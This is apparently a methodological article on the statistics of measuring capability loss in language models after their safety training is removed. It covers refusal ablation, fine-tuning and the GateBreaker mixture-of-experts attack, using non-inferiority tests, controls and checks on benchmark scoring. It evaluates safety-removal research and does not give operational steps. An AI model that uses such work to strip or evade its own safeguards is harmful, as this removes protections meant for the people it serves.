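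One of the real compressed models shows the opposite pattern. Over all six benchmarks, it lost 577 questions and gained 549, and the pooled test found no clear drop (p = 0.21). But on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it lost 17 questions and gained only 4, and the largest-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.01. In simulations, Kübler and colleagues found that pooling works best when the damage is spread evenly across benchmarks, the largest-drop test works best when it affects one benchmark, and Fisher's method does reasonably well in both cases.

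Kübler and colleagues suggest reporting a drop if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%. That could push the false-alarm rate as high as 15%, although it stayed lower in their simulations. For safety removal, choosing one main test before scoring the models is cleaner. Pooling is a sensible default for an edit that might weaken the model generally, while Fisher's method is safer if the edit might hurt only one ability.

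The pooled test counts every question equally, so it doesn't match an average that counts every benchmark equally. The standard error of that average over five tests is one fifth of √(*f*₁/*n*₁ + … + *f*₅/*n*₅), where *fᵢ* is the flip rate on benchmark *i* and *nᵢ* is its number of questions. At a 10% flip rate, the standard error is 0.57 points and the smallest detectable drop in the average is 1.4 points. RTE accounts for 44% of the variance, though it has under 7% of the questions.

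### Noise from training

The noise discussed so far comes from the choice of questions and from rounding. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safety training also adds noise to the weights, which depend on the order of the training examples, the random seed, and when training stops.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) scored the last 30 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of models under development. The ARC-Challenge scores of models with a billion parameters varied over a range of 1.7 points. The models were hardly improving by then, so the score a researcher published would have depended on which checkpoint they happened to keep.

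The variation between checkpoints depends on the benchmark. In four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the standard deviation between checkpoints was 0.7% to 0.9% of the score on WinoGrande, 1.4% to 2.1% on ARC-Challenge and 2.0% to 3.0% on OpenBookQA. For a model that scores 80%, this is roughly 0.6 points on WinoGrande, 1.1 to 1.7 on ARC-Challenge and 1.6 to 2.4 on OpenBookQA. A two-point change on OpenBookQA could therefore come solely from when training stopped.

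Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models of the same size, ten with different random starting points and ten with the training text in different orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between these models. Comparing a few late checkpoints can therefore help identify unstable scores without training more models, and averaging the checkpoints' scores reduces the noise. These findings come from the long first stage of training. Safety removal usually involves a far shorter run, where scores might vary less or, with aggressive settings, much more.

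McNemar's test doesn't account for variation between training runs. It can show that one set of weights is worse than another on a type of question, but the cause could be an unlucky training run. Researchers have long known that retraining alone makes models disagree, and *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that they call this "churn". Wang compared models that differed only in their random starting point. On one factual test, significant differences turned up more often than the nominal rate, so some training runs had produced better models than others. On HellaSwag, they turned up less often.

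### From one modified model to a removal method

Even a p-value of 0.001 for one modified model is weak evidence about the removal method, because a second run of the same method might have done no damage. The sample size for a claim about a method is the number of independently modified models, regardless of how many questions each answered.

Suppose a researcher removes the safety training from the same original model five times, using different random starting points and orders of the training data, and the RTE drops are 2.9, 0.4, 1.8, 3.6 and −0.7 points. The mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so the standard error of the mean is 1.8/√5, or 0.8 points. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean, from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 3.8. If the researcher had published only the fourth run, the method would have seemed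 to lower the RTE score by 3.6 points. The interval covers only the variation between runs, since all five models came from the same original and answered the same 277 questions.

Kübler and colleagues propose averaging the results for each question across the five runs before comparing them with the original model's answers. Treating the runs as 1,385 separate questions would be a mistake because, as they point out, repeating the same questions can make a p-value as small as one likes without adding information about other questions.

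Edits that involve no training also need repeating, because many of them are calculated from a sample of prompts or texts, and another sample would give a different edit. Singh tested this on two compression methods that use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. In one case, the two methods were 0.58 points apart on average, but 17.7% of the answers differed in correctness. For refusal ablation, the equivalent check is to recalculate the edit from several sets of prompts.

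When a study covers several original models, a rough check is to count how many got worse. If the safety-removal method had no tendency either way, each model would be as likely to gain as to lose, and five losses out of five would happen about 3% of the time. Four out of four would happen about 6% of the time, so a study with four original models can't reach the 5% level with this test, however large the drops. Closely related models provide weaker evidence because they are likely to respond to the same edit in the same way.

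## Supporting a claim that little was lost

A drop that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model kept its abilities. A significance test assumes that the edit did no harm, and a large p-value means only that the data are consistent with that assumption. Treating it as proof of preservation favors weak experiments, because a benchmark with fewer questions is less likely to show a significant drop even when the model has lost abilities.

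Medical researchers often used to claim equivalence after a test for a difference gave a non-significant result. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a paper on comparing rural health facilities with referral facilities, cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that had investigated or concluded equivalence. Researchers made this mistake in 67% of the reports and used a suitable test with a limit set in advance in only 23%.

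Much of the evidence on compressed language models is too weak to show whether compression affected accuracy. In 1,207 of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, the data neither showed a significant change in accuracy nor ruled out a change of more than two points.

### Non-inferiority testing step by step

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the edit cost at least a stated amount of accuracy, and asks whether the data contradict it. The stated amount is the non-inferiority margin, and any smaller loss counts as negligible. The researcher should:

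1. Fix the margin, and the score it applies to, before scoring the modified model.
2. Score both models on the same questions, then calculate the drop and its paired standard error.
3. Add 1.645 standard errors to the drop, which gives the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the loss.
4. Accept the claim only if that figure is below the margin.

If the true loss were exactly as large as the margin, the modified model would pass only about 5% of the time.

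Suppose the margin is two points and the modified model loses one point. Here are invented results for OpenBookQA alone and for all five tests pooled, with about 10% of the answers flipping in each case:

| | OpenBookQA | Five tests pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 4,259 |
| Lost | 28 | 236 |
| Gained | 23 | 193 |
| Drop, in points | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard error | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 90% interval for the loss | −1.3 to 3.3 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
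| One-sided p-value for a drop | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Loss of two points ruled out? | No | Yes |

The drop is the same on OpenBookQA and on the pooled questions, but only the pooled result supports the claim that the model lost less than two points. A researcher who relied on the p-values would draw the opposite conclusion, because the loss is not significant on OpenBookQA, where it could be as large as 3.3 points, but is significant on the pooled questions. The pooled result shows that the model did get slightly worse, but by less than the two-point margin.

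*NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, found four models whose scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well within a ten-point margin. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* warns that a treatment can be definitely worse and still pass a noninferiority test, which is why the choice of margin matters so much.

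The OpenBookQA result is inconclusive. It doesn't show that the loss exceeded two points, which would require the whole interval to lie above two.

An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin, so the whole interval must lie between −2 and 2. Non-inferiority is enough to claim that little was lost, while equivalence suits the stronger claim that the edit left the scores practically unchanged. No test can show that two models are exactly equal, because that would take an infinite sample (*Through the looking glass*).

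A model can pass on the pooled score and still fail an individual test. RTE, for example, has so few questions that even a large loss there barely changes the pooled score. A researcher who wants to claim that the model kept its ability on all five tests needs to show that it passes each one separately. Because the model must pass all five, no correction for multiple testing is necessary, but results on the smaller tests will often be inconclusive.

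For an 80% chance of passing, the number of questions needed is approximately

questions = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √*f* / (*m* − *d*))²

where *f* is the flip rate, *m* is the margin and *d* is the true loss. Singh sets the true loss to zero and estimates that WinoGrande would need 1,416 questions for a two-point margin at its typical flip rate, slightly more than its development set contains. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

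A real loss makes the test much harder to pass. With a true loss of one point, a two-point margin and a 10% flip rate, the formula gives about 6,200 questions. The five-test suite would pass only about two times in three.

### Choosing the margin

Papers that call a loss "minimal" or "negligible" rarely state how large a loss would have been too much. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words, and the other six gave only the measured result, which can't also be the standard for judging that result.

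Some recent studies state a margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two points of accuracy and recommends a smaller margin for people for whom errors have serious consequences. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses three points, or about 16 of its 542 coding tasks. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) fixed a margin of 0.02 and later found that this was close to the gap between the best and worst of three training runs that differed only in their random seed. That gap is a useful reference when safety is removed by further training, because it shows how much a score can change from the random seed alone.

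According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, the margin in a drug trial should at the very least be smaller than the standard drug's proven advantage over a placebo, because otherwise a useless drug could pass. For a benchmark, the margin should likewise be smaller than the original model's advantage over guessing. If the original scores 72% on CoLA, where guessing scores 69%, a five-point margin could pass a model that has lost all ability to judge grammar.

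Within that limit, the margin depends on who will use the result. A developer who claims that a defence doesn't make a model less capable for ordinary users should probably use one point or less, because every user bears the loss. A researcher who argues that refusal and general ability are separate also needs a narrow margin, since even a small loss counts against the argument. For someone estimating the potential for misuse, five points might be acceptable, because a stripped model that has lost five points on school science may be almost as dangerous as one that has lost none. The serious mistake in that case would be to believe that an edit had disabled the model when it hadn't, and an inconclusive non-inferiority test is not evidence that the model was disabled.

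A cap on the measured drop is weaker than a non-inferiority margin. Hossain and colleagues, for example, capped the drop at a tenth of the MMLU-Pro score, measured on 560 questions. A model that starts at 59% could have a measured drop of 5.8 points and stay under the cap, but at a 10% flip rate the upper end of the interval would be 8.0 points. The cap is reasonable for choosing among attack settings, which is its purpose in TamperBench, but it doesn't establish that the true loss is under a tenth. The results also depend on the cap, since loosening it to a fifth produced more harmful models, especially from Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

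Researchers who didn't fix a margin in advance shouldn't choose one afterwards that their result meets. *PRISM* (2026) adopted a margin of seven points at a reviewer's suggestion, after the results were in, and labels the analysis exploratory. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* takes a better approach and reports the smallest margin each result would have passed. In the invented example, that margin is 3.3 points for OpenBookQA and 1.8 for the pooled questions. Readers can then compare it with the loss they would tolerate.

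### Three controls

A narrow interval around a small drop is convincing only if the test would have detected a real loss. Medical researchers call this ability assay sensitivity. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* gives its absence as a second reason, besides a small sample, why a study may find no difference. Three additional runs help to establish assay sensitivity and to identify the cause of any drop.

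Rerunning the unmodified model shows how much its score varies when the weights stay the same. This matters most when the model's replies are partly random. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the same 27 mathematics problems twice. The model solved 19 the first time and 15 the second. If the second run had come from an edited model, the lower score would have looked like damage from the edit.

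Comparing safety removal with a random modification of the same size helps separate the effect of removing refusal from the effect of disturbing the weights. If both edits lower the score equally, the loss probably has little to do with refusal. Several random edits are better than one because they give a range of scores for comparison. Researchers should also measure how far each edit moves the weights, since applying the same procedure to a random direction may change them much less. When safety removal involves further training, the equivalent control is the same amount of training on harmless examples.

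The remaining control is a modification known to do damage. Kaplan stored the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in only three bits each, and the number of mathematics problems solved fell from 19 to 12. The damaged model had the same outcome as the original on 39 of 40 easier arithmetic problems, so a study that used only those problems would have found almost no loss. Ideally, the damage should be slightly larger than the margin, because a test that detects severe damage may still miss a three-point drop.

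### An MMLU check with a random control

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied whether a model can recognise afterwards that an attacker wrote the start of one of its replies. Refusal ablation nearly eliminated this ability. To check that the edit hadn't simply damaged the models, they scored six of the models on 1,000 MMLU questions and repeated the test after ablating a random direction.

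| Model | Original score (%) | Change after refusal ablation, in points | Change after random ablation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

They concluded that both edits left "general capability intact", with changes of at most "2.1% of base". The largest change, Qwen3-32B's fall from 74.7% to 72.6%, is 2.1 percentage points, or 2.8% of the base score.

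The paper prints only total scores for this check, without question-by-question answers, a margin, a confidence interval or a rerun. The standard error for Qwen3-32B therefore depends on an unknown flip rate. These are the results for three plausible rates:

| Flip rate | Lost | Gained | 90% interval for the loss | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 15 | 0.9 to 3.3 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 61 | 40 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 0.02 |
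| 20% | 111 | 90 | −0.2 to 4.4 | 0.08 |

Qwen3-32B fails a two-point margin at any flip rate because its measured drop is already larger than two points. It meets a three-point margin only if about 3% of the answers or fewer flipped, and it meets a five-point margin in all three cases. The data support a claim that this model was undamaged only if a loss of around four points counts as no damage.

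These results don't prove damage either. Qwen3-32B had the largest drop of the six models, so some of that drop may be due to chance. After a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons, it would be significant only in the first row. But random ablation changed no model's score by more than 0.6 points, so Qwen3-32B's 2.1-point drop looks unusual. Testing a few more random directions on Qwen3-32B and comparing the paired answers would help settle whether the drop reflects damage.

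The claim that little was lost is much better supported for the method than for any single model. Refusal ablation lowered the average score of the six models by only 0.1 points. Treating the models as the sample gives a rough 90% interval from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 0.9, so the average would just pass a one-point margin on MMLU. However, five of the six models come from only two families, and the average doesn't rule out damage to an individual model.

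A rerun might also have exposed a problem with Qwen3-14B. The unmodified model scored 64.8% in this check but 75.6% on the 500 MMLU questions that Nguyen and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper, although they describe the same scoring method for both. The 10.8-point gap is more than four standard errors, which is too large for the choice of questions to explain. If a scoring fault caused the lower figure, it could also have hidden a loss of capability.

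The 500-question test provides a partial positive control. Some of the further training in the same study lowered two Llama models' scores by 4.8 and 4.4 points, so an MMLU test of this kind can register losses of that size.

Nguyen and colleagues have published their code, so it should be possible to repeat the check and save each answer. The answers also need question labels so that they can be matched across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept individual results but didn't link them across conditions, which ruled out a paired test.

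### Null tests and known doses

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used a more complete set of controls. It measured changes in behaviour, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs, but the design would work equally well for capability.

Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero for two of the 40, the 5% expected by chance. As a positive control, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice in which a known share of the answers was subtly harmful. The comparison model had the same amount of training on correct advice, so any difference came from the harmful content. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the rate of acceptable answers fell by 5 points when a quarter of the training answers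 were harmful, 15 when half were, and 43 when all were.

A graded series like this is more informative than one badly damaged model because it shows how small a change the test can detect. The 5-point fall wasn't significant, and its 90% interval included falls of up to 9.2 points. Kaplan therefore says only that the test detected no difference, not that the two models are equivalent.

The study's limits for "no effect" are a weaker example to follow because Kaplan used five points as a reference but states that it wasn't fixed before the measurements. Kaplan's earlier study of output quality fixed its limit beforehand, at 0.3 on a seven-point scale, and recorded a prediction for every modified model. A study of safety removal could combine that advance commitment with the later study's repeated runs and graded damage.

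Even a well-supported finding of equivalence applies only to the conditions of the test. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful and reasoning was on, the 90% interval for the change in Kaplan's self-interest score was within three points of zero. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower than the comparison model.

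## Reading the drops benchmark by benchmark

*GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) studied eight mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. It scored them on the usual five tests before and after safety removal and reports "no significant drop in task performance". Average accuracy across all models and tests fell from 64.3% to 60.0%.

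The table gives each original model's accuracy, followed by the change in points after safety removal.

| Model | CoLA | RTE | WinoGrande | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.7 (0.0) | 83.4 (+1.2) | 69.4 (−7.2) | 32.4 (−3.2) | 39.1 (−0.6) | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.0 (+0.2) | 88.1 (−0.7) | 75.0 (+0.5) | 88.6 (−14.4) | 92.3 (0.0) | −2.9 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 84.0 (0.0) | 85.4 (+2.0) | 13.0 (0.0) | 35.2 (−1.0) | 63.9 (−20.8) | −4.0 |
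| Mixtral-8x7B | 84.6 (+0.2) | 85.9 (−4.2) | 64.6 (0.0) | 72.0 (+5.2) | 79.3 (−11.9) | −2.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 79.9 (−6.6) | 75.8 (−2.1) | 55.5 (−2.5) | 73.8 (−13.8) | 72.6 (−8.4) | −6.7 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 75.1 (−23.8) | 76.9 (−1.4) | 44.2 (−2.2) | 82.0 (−5.6) | 67.9 (+2.2) | −6.2 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 36.2 (0.0) | 60.7 (−1.5) | 31.3 (0.0) | 34.4 (+1.0) | 33.1 (−7.7) | −1.6 |
| OpenPangu-72B | 84.0 (−8.2) | 89.9 (−16.3) | 49.6 (−8.1) | 30.0 (−5.0) | 27.1 (−6.0) | −8.7 |
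| Mean | 74.9 (−4.8) | 80.8 (−2.9) | 50.3 (−2.4) | 56.0 (−4.6) | 59.4 (−6.7) | −4.3 |

Few scores fell by close to the average of 4.3 points. The median change was a drop of 1.8 points, but six scores fell by more than ten points, and the four largest drops account for 44% of the net loss. Qwen3-30B lost only 2.9 points on average, and that loss came entirely from OpenBookQA because the model's small changes on the other tests cancel out.

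Even the average drop is hard to call insignificant. All eight models lost accuracy on average, which would happen about once in 256 times if safety removal were equally likely to raise or lower a model's average score. Wu and colleagues include no significance test in their analysis of these scores, so they may mean "significant" only in the everyday sense.

### Four drops too large to be noise

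Total scores don't reveal the flip rate, which determines the smallest detectable drop, but they do limit it. Besides being at least as large as the drop, the flip rate can't exceed the two models' combined share of right answers, or their combined share of wrong ones, because each flip uses up one of each. These limits give a range for each of the four largest drops:

| Model and test | Right answers | Drop, in points | Possible flip rate | Smallest detectable drop |
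|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE, CoLA | 783 → 535 of 1,043 | 23.8 | 24% to 74% | 3.8 to 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, ARC-Challenge | 191 → 129 of 299 | 20.8 | 21% to 93% | 6.6 to 13.9 |
| OpenPangu-72B, RTE | 249 → 204 of 277 | 16.3 | 16% to 37% | 6.0 to 9.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, OpenBookQA | 443 → 371 of 500 | 14.4 | 14% to 37% | 4.2 to 6.8 |

All four drops exceed the top of their range and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons. Ten more drops would be large enough to detect at a flip rate of 20%.

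The ARC figures assume 299 questions, the size of ARC-Challenge's development set, rather than the usual 1,172. Of the 16 ARC scores Wu and colleagues printed, 14 correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 299, and only about five would do so by chance, so Wu and colleagues probably used the development set. Using the smaller set roughly doubles the smallest detectable drop.

### Unchanged scores that carry no information

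Phi-3.5-MoE scored 13.0% on WinoGrande both before and after safety removal. Guessing would give about 50%, and a model that picked the wrong option 87% of the time would have to be able to identify the right one. More likely, the scoring program misread most of the replies or compared them with the wrong labels.

Microsoft's own figures support this. Its description of the model, *Phi 3.5 MoE instruct*, lists 81.3% on WinoGrande, 89.6% on OpenBookQA and 91.0% on ARC-Challenge. Wu and colleagues report 13.0%, 35.2% and 63.9% for the original model. Microsoft showed the model five or ten solved examples first, which can raise a score, but that is very unlikely to explain a 68-point gap on WinoGrande.

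Hunyuan-A13B's CoLA score is almost as suspicious, and it is again identical before and after safety removal, at 36.2%. Calling every sentence unacceptable would score about 31%, so the model may have done nearly that, or the program may have failed to read many of its replies. Either way, the unchanged score is not evidence that the model kept its grammatical judgement.

GPT-OSS-20B's CoLA score stayed at 69.7%, which Wu and colleagues cite as an example of a preserved score. But the model classified only about eight more sentences correctly than it would have by always answering "acceptable". A model that gave that answer almost every time would get nearly the same score before and after any edit.

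Six of the 16 score changes on CoLA and WinoGrande are exactly 0.0. If a tenth of the answers had flipped, gains and losses would cancel exactly in only about one comparison in 20. The recorded answers therefore probably changed very little, either because those models were undamaged or because the scoring couldn't register a change, and telling which would require the saved replies.

WinoGrande is the least informative column. The original models average 50.3%, almost exactly the score expected from guessing, and four of them score below 50%. DeepSeek-MoE scores 44.2%, but *PuzzleMoE* (2025), a study of model compression, measured 70.1% for a version of the same model. OpenPangu-72B scores 49.6%, but its developers report 75.6% for the base model in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), using five solved examples.

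OpenPangu-72B also started barely above chance on the science tests. It began at 27.1% on ARC-Challenge and 30.0% on OpenBookQA, and guessing gives 25% on both, so losing knowledge could have lowered its scores by only about two points on ARC and five on OpenBookQA. Its ARC score actually fell six points, nearly three times its margin over guessing, which makes the chance-corrected loss meaningless. The low starting scores are also doubtful, because the developers report that the base model scored 87.4% on MMLU, a much broader test of knowledge.

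### RTE: lost inference or unreadable replies

A drop on RTE may mean that a model has become worse at judging what follows from a text, that it now favours one of the two answers, or that the scoring program can read fewer of its replies. OpenPangu-72B's fall from 89.9% to 73.6% could have any of these causes, but its results on the other tests suggest the third.

On WinoGrande, OpenPangu-72B fell from about 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 41.5%. Losing common sense shouldn't push a model so far below guessing, but unreadable replies would, because the scoring program marks them wrong. If the same share of replies became unreadable on every test, all scores would fall by the same proportion, including those that came from guessing. OpenPangu-72B lost 16% of its score on WinoGrande, 17% on OpenBookQA, 18% on RTE and 22% on ARC. CoLA is the exception, with a loss of 10%.

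One would expect this pattern if roughly one reply in six had become unreadable. The evidence is indirect, and reading a hundred saved replies would test this explanation. The unreadable replies might be correct answers in a new format, in which case better extraction would recover the points. They might also be gibberish, which would be a real loss of capability, though not specifically of inference.

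If the replies are readable, the next step is to count each model's answers separately for the pairs where the first text implies the second and the pairs where it doesn't. A model that has become more likely to answer "entailed" will improve on the first kind of pair and get worse on the other, while one that has lost the ability to judge implication will usually get worse on both. A larger inference test can then show whether the loss extends beyond RTE's 277 questions.

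### CoLA: lost judgement or a shifted preference

DeepSeek-MoE's fall from 75.1% to 51.3% on CoLA involves more than any loss of grammatical judgement, because a model with no such judgement would still score 69% by always answering "acceptable". The fall also involves a change in how often the model gives each answer, or in how many replies the program can read.

A confusion matrix, which counts the model's answers separately for each true label, can distinguish these explanations. The following counts are invented, but the accuracies match DeepSeek-MoE's.

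| | Original model | Judgement lost | Preference shifted | Replies unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable sentences judged correctly, of 719 | 640 | 384 | 230 | 437 |
| Unacceptable sentences judged correctly, of 324 | 143 | 151 | 305 | 98 |
| Unreadable replies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 330 |
| Accuracy | 75.1% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| d′ (readable replies only) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last row is a measure from signal detection theory that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer. The calculation uses the share of acceptable sentences that the model calls acceptable and the share of unacceptable sentences that it calls acceptable. It converts each share to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. A model that accepts both kinds of sentence equally often gets zero.

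In the "preference shifted" column, the model distinguishes good sentences from bad ones as well as before, but its threshold for accepting one is much higher. The Matthews correlation is less suited to separating lost ability from changed preference, because a change of preference alone lowers it from 0.37 to 0.28.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, propose a simpler check. They measure a model's accuracy separately on questions where the right answer is "yes" and questions where it is "no", and report the lower score as its "competence floor". Only nine of their 29 models beat chance by this measure, mostly because the others strongly favoured one answer.

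The competence floor is useful for detecting a preference, but it can't show whether the model lost ability. In the invented example, it falls from 44% to 32% when only the preference shifts, and rises to 47% when the model loses all judgement. Reports therefore need to include both accuracies, not just the lower one.

A preference for answering "yes" or "no" can make two versions of one model score very differently. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions about short stories. The base version scored 59.0% and the tuned version 86.6%. To correct for each model's preference, they measured its average log-probabilities for "yes" and "no" on 100 questions, half with each right answer, and subtracted those averages from its log-probabilities on the remaining questions. The scores rose to 87.9% and 88.7%, narrowing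 the gap from 27.6 points to 0.8.

The same correction would also diagnose the drops on CoLA and RTE. If a drop disappears once both models are corrected, a shifted preference probably caused it. Each model needs its own correction, because Bhatt and Ivanova found that a correction taken from one model worked well on another only about 10% of the time.

Safety removal may not push a model towards "yes". All 12 of Bhatt and Ivanova's models leaned moderately towards "no" on yes-or-no questions, while Hasan and colleagues found that the direction varied by model. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that putting questions in yes-or-no form significantly changed the answers of five models on nine tasks.

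A grammar test that avoids yes-or-no answers is therefore a useful follow-up. The researcher can give the model "The nurse woke the baby" and "The nurse slept the baby" separately and check which one it assigns a higher probability. If DeepSeek-MoE still gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability as often as before, it has probably kept most of its grammatical ability. Its RTE score fell by only 1.4 points, which suggests the problem is specific to CoLA and not a general failure to understand sentences or give two-option answers.

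### OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge: lost science or changed choices

OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge overlap in science content, so their results can be checked against each other. Qwen3-30B lost 14.4 points on OpenBookQA after safety removal, but its ARC-Challenge score stayed at 92.3%. If the model had lost much of its school science knowledge, its ARC-Challenge score should have fallen too. Something specific to OpenBookQA better explains the drop. It could be the prompt, the option letters or the way the questions combine a fact with everyday knowledge.

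Phi-3.5-MoE shows the opposite pattern, losing 20.8 points on ARC-Challenge and only 1.0 on OpenBookQA. This comparison is much weaker because the original model scored only 35.2% on OpenBookQA, which left little room for a loss of science knowledge to show. Its ARC score was also 27 points below Microsoft's figure before the edit, so a scoring problem may already have existed and then become worse.

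Across all eight models, larger drops on one science test tended to go with smaller drops on the other (correlation −0.44). Eight models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but if the models had lost science knowledge, the two drops should have been positively correlated.

For Qwen3-30B, reordering the options would test whether the model has started to favour certain letters. The researcher rotates the four options so that each appears once in every position, then averages the results. This takes 2,000 prompts for 500 questions. If the modified model does as well as the original on average, the drop came from the positions of the right answers.

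Two measurements from this test are worth reporting alongside accuracy: the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order of the options, and the imbalance in how often it picks each letter on those questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which covers 41 model checkpoints and 12 benchmarks, finds that the share varies with a model's accuracy and uncertainty, and that the imbalance varies with its preference for particular letters. A rise in the share therefore suggests that the model is less sure of its answers, while a rise in the imbalance suggests a new letter preference.

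Accuracy can't replace these measurements. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna, 2026) tested four models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge and found that accuracy and sensitivity to order don't consistently move together. One prompting method made GPT's answers on MMLU more stable without significantly changing its accuracy.

### WinoGrande: lost common sense or a preference for one name

GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 69.4% to 62.2% on WinoGrande is more informative than most other results in that column, because both scores are well above chance. The model may have become worse at using everyday knowledge, but it may also have started choosing the first name more often.

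The two sentences in a WinoGrande pair have opposite answers, so a model that always picks the first name gets exactly one right. Where both sentences survived the benchmark's filtering, the researcher can count the pairs in which each model gets both right. If the modified model gets only one right in many more pairs, it is picking the same name for both sentences more often and is probably relying on a preference. If it gets both wrong more often, a preference for one position can't be the reason.

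### Whether lost knowledge is gone or only hidden

Even when the scoring is sound and the model's preferences haven't changed, a lower score doesn't prove that the edit erased knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

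The model still knew the facts. Zheng and colleagues retrained it for one pass through half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, which covered different facts. It answered at least 96% of them correctly, even though this test required the complete answer and the earlier one only its first token. The model had mostly lost the ability to use what it knew to answer that kind of question.

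In a similar experiment, Palit, Draye and colleagues (*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, 2026) found that a model's recall of old facts collapsed and then partly recovered while it trained only on new ones. In a simplified model, training pushed the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. This made the right answers inaccessible but left the differences between the facts mostly intact. Continued training gradually erased individual facts, and that loss was lasting.

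Both experiments used invented facts and further training, so they are weaker evidence about edits made without training. They do suggest a test for a drop like Qwen3-30B's. The researcher could briefly train both the original and the modified model on the same few hundred OpenBookQA training questions, then score both again. If the gap closes, the modified model had probably kept most of the knowledge. Trying several differently worded prompts is easier, and Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which a new prompt restored abilities a model seemed to have lost.

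The distinction matters for estimates of misuse because someone who asks one question and gives up will not get the hidden knowledge, but a determined user may be able to recover it with a different prompt or a little training.

### What a gain may mean

Eight of the 40 scores rose after safety removal. Wu and colleagues suggest that some models benefit slightly from losing their safety constraints, and that removing them may reveal abilities that safety training had suppressed. Most of the gains are far too small to support this. On CoLA, Qwen3-30B and Mixtral-8x7B each classified about two more sentences correctly, and on RTE, GPT-OSS-20B answered about three more questions correctly. It would be inconsistent to count these as improvements while dismissing much larger drops as insignificant.

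Mixtral-8x7B's gain on OpenBookQA is the only serious candidate for a real improvement. Its score rose from 72.0% to 77.2%, or 26 more correct answers. Because this is the largest gain among 40 comparisons, it needs a correction for multiple testing. It would remain significant only if fewer than about 13% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The model's ARC score also fell by 11.9 points, so it is unlikely that the edit released a general ability in science.

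The gain could still come from suppressed ability, because needless refusals lower the original model's score. The saved replies would show how many there were, and refusals could explain the whole gain only if the original model refused at least 26 of the 500 questions. If it refused none, a change in letter preference, fewer unreadable replies or chance would be more plausible, and the follow-ups would be the same as for a drop.

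Edits unrelated to safety can raise scores too. *PuzzleMoE* compressed models by merging some of their sub-networks, using 16 different random groupings at each level of compression. At the milder level, 14 of the 16 compressed versions of DeepSeek-MoE scored higher on WinoGrande than the original, though by just half a point on average. At the stronger level, 15 of 16 beat the original on the yes-or-no test BoolQ, by up to 3.5 points. The merging wasn't aimed at refusals, so there is little reason to think these gains came from abilities that safety training had suppressed.

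The random groupings also show that a method that usually lowers a score can raise it in a single version by chance. The original Qwen3 model in that study scored 52.7% on ARC-Challenge. Its 16 more heavily compressed versions averaged 51.0% and ranged from 47.4% to 54.8%.

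## Checking for losses that short multiple-choice tests miss

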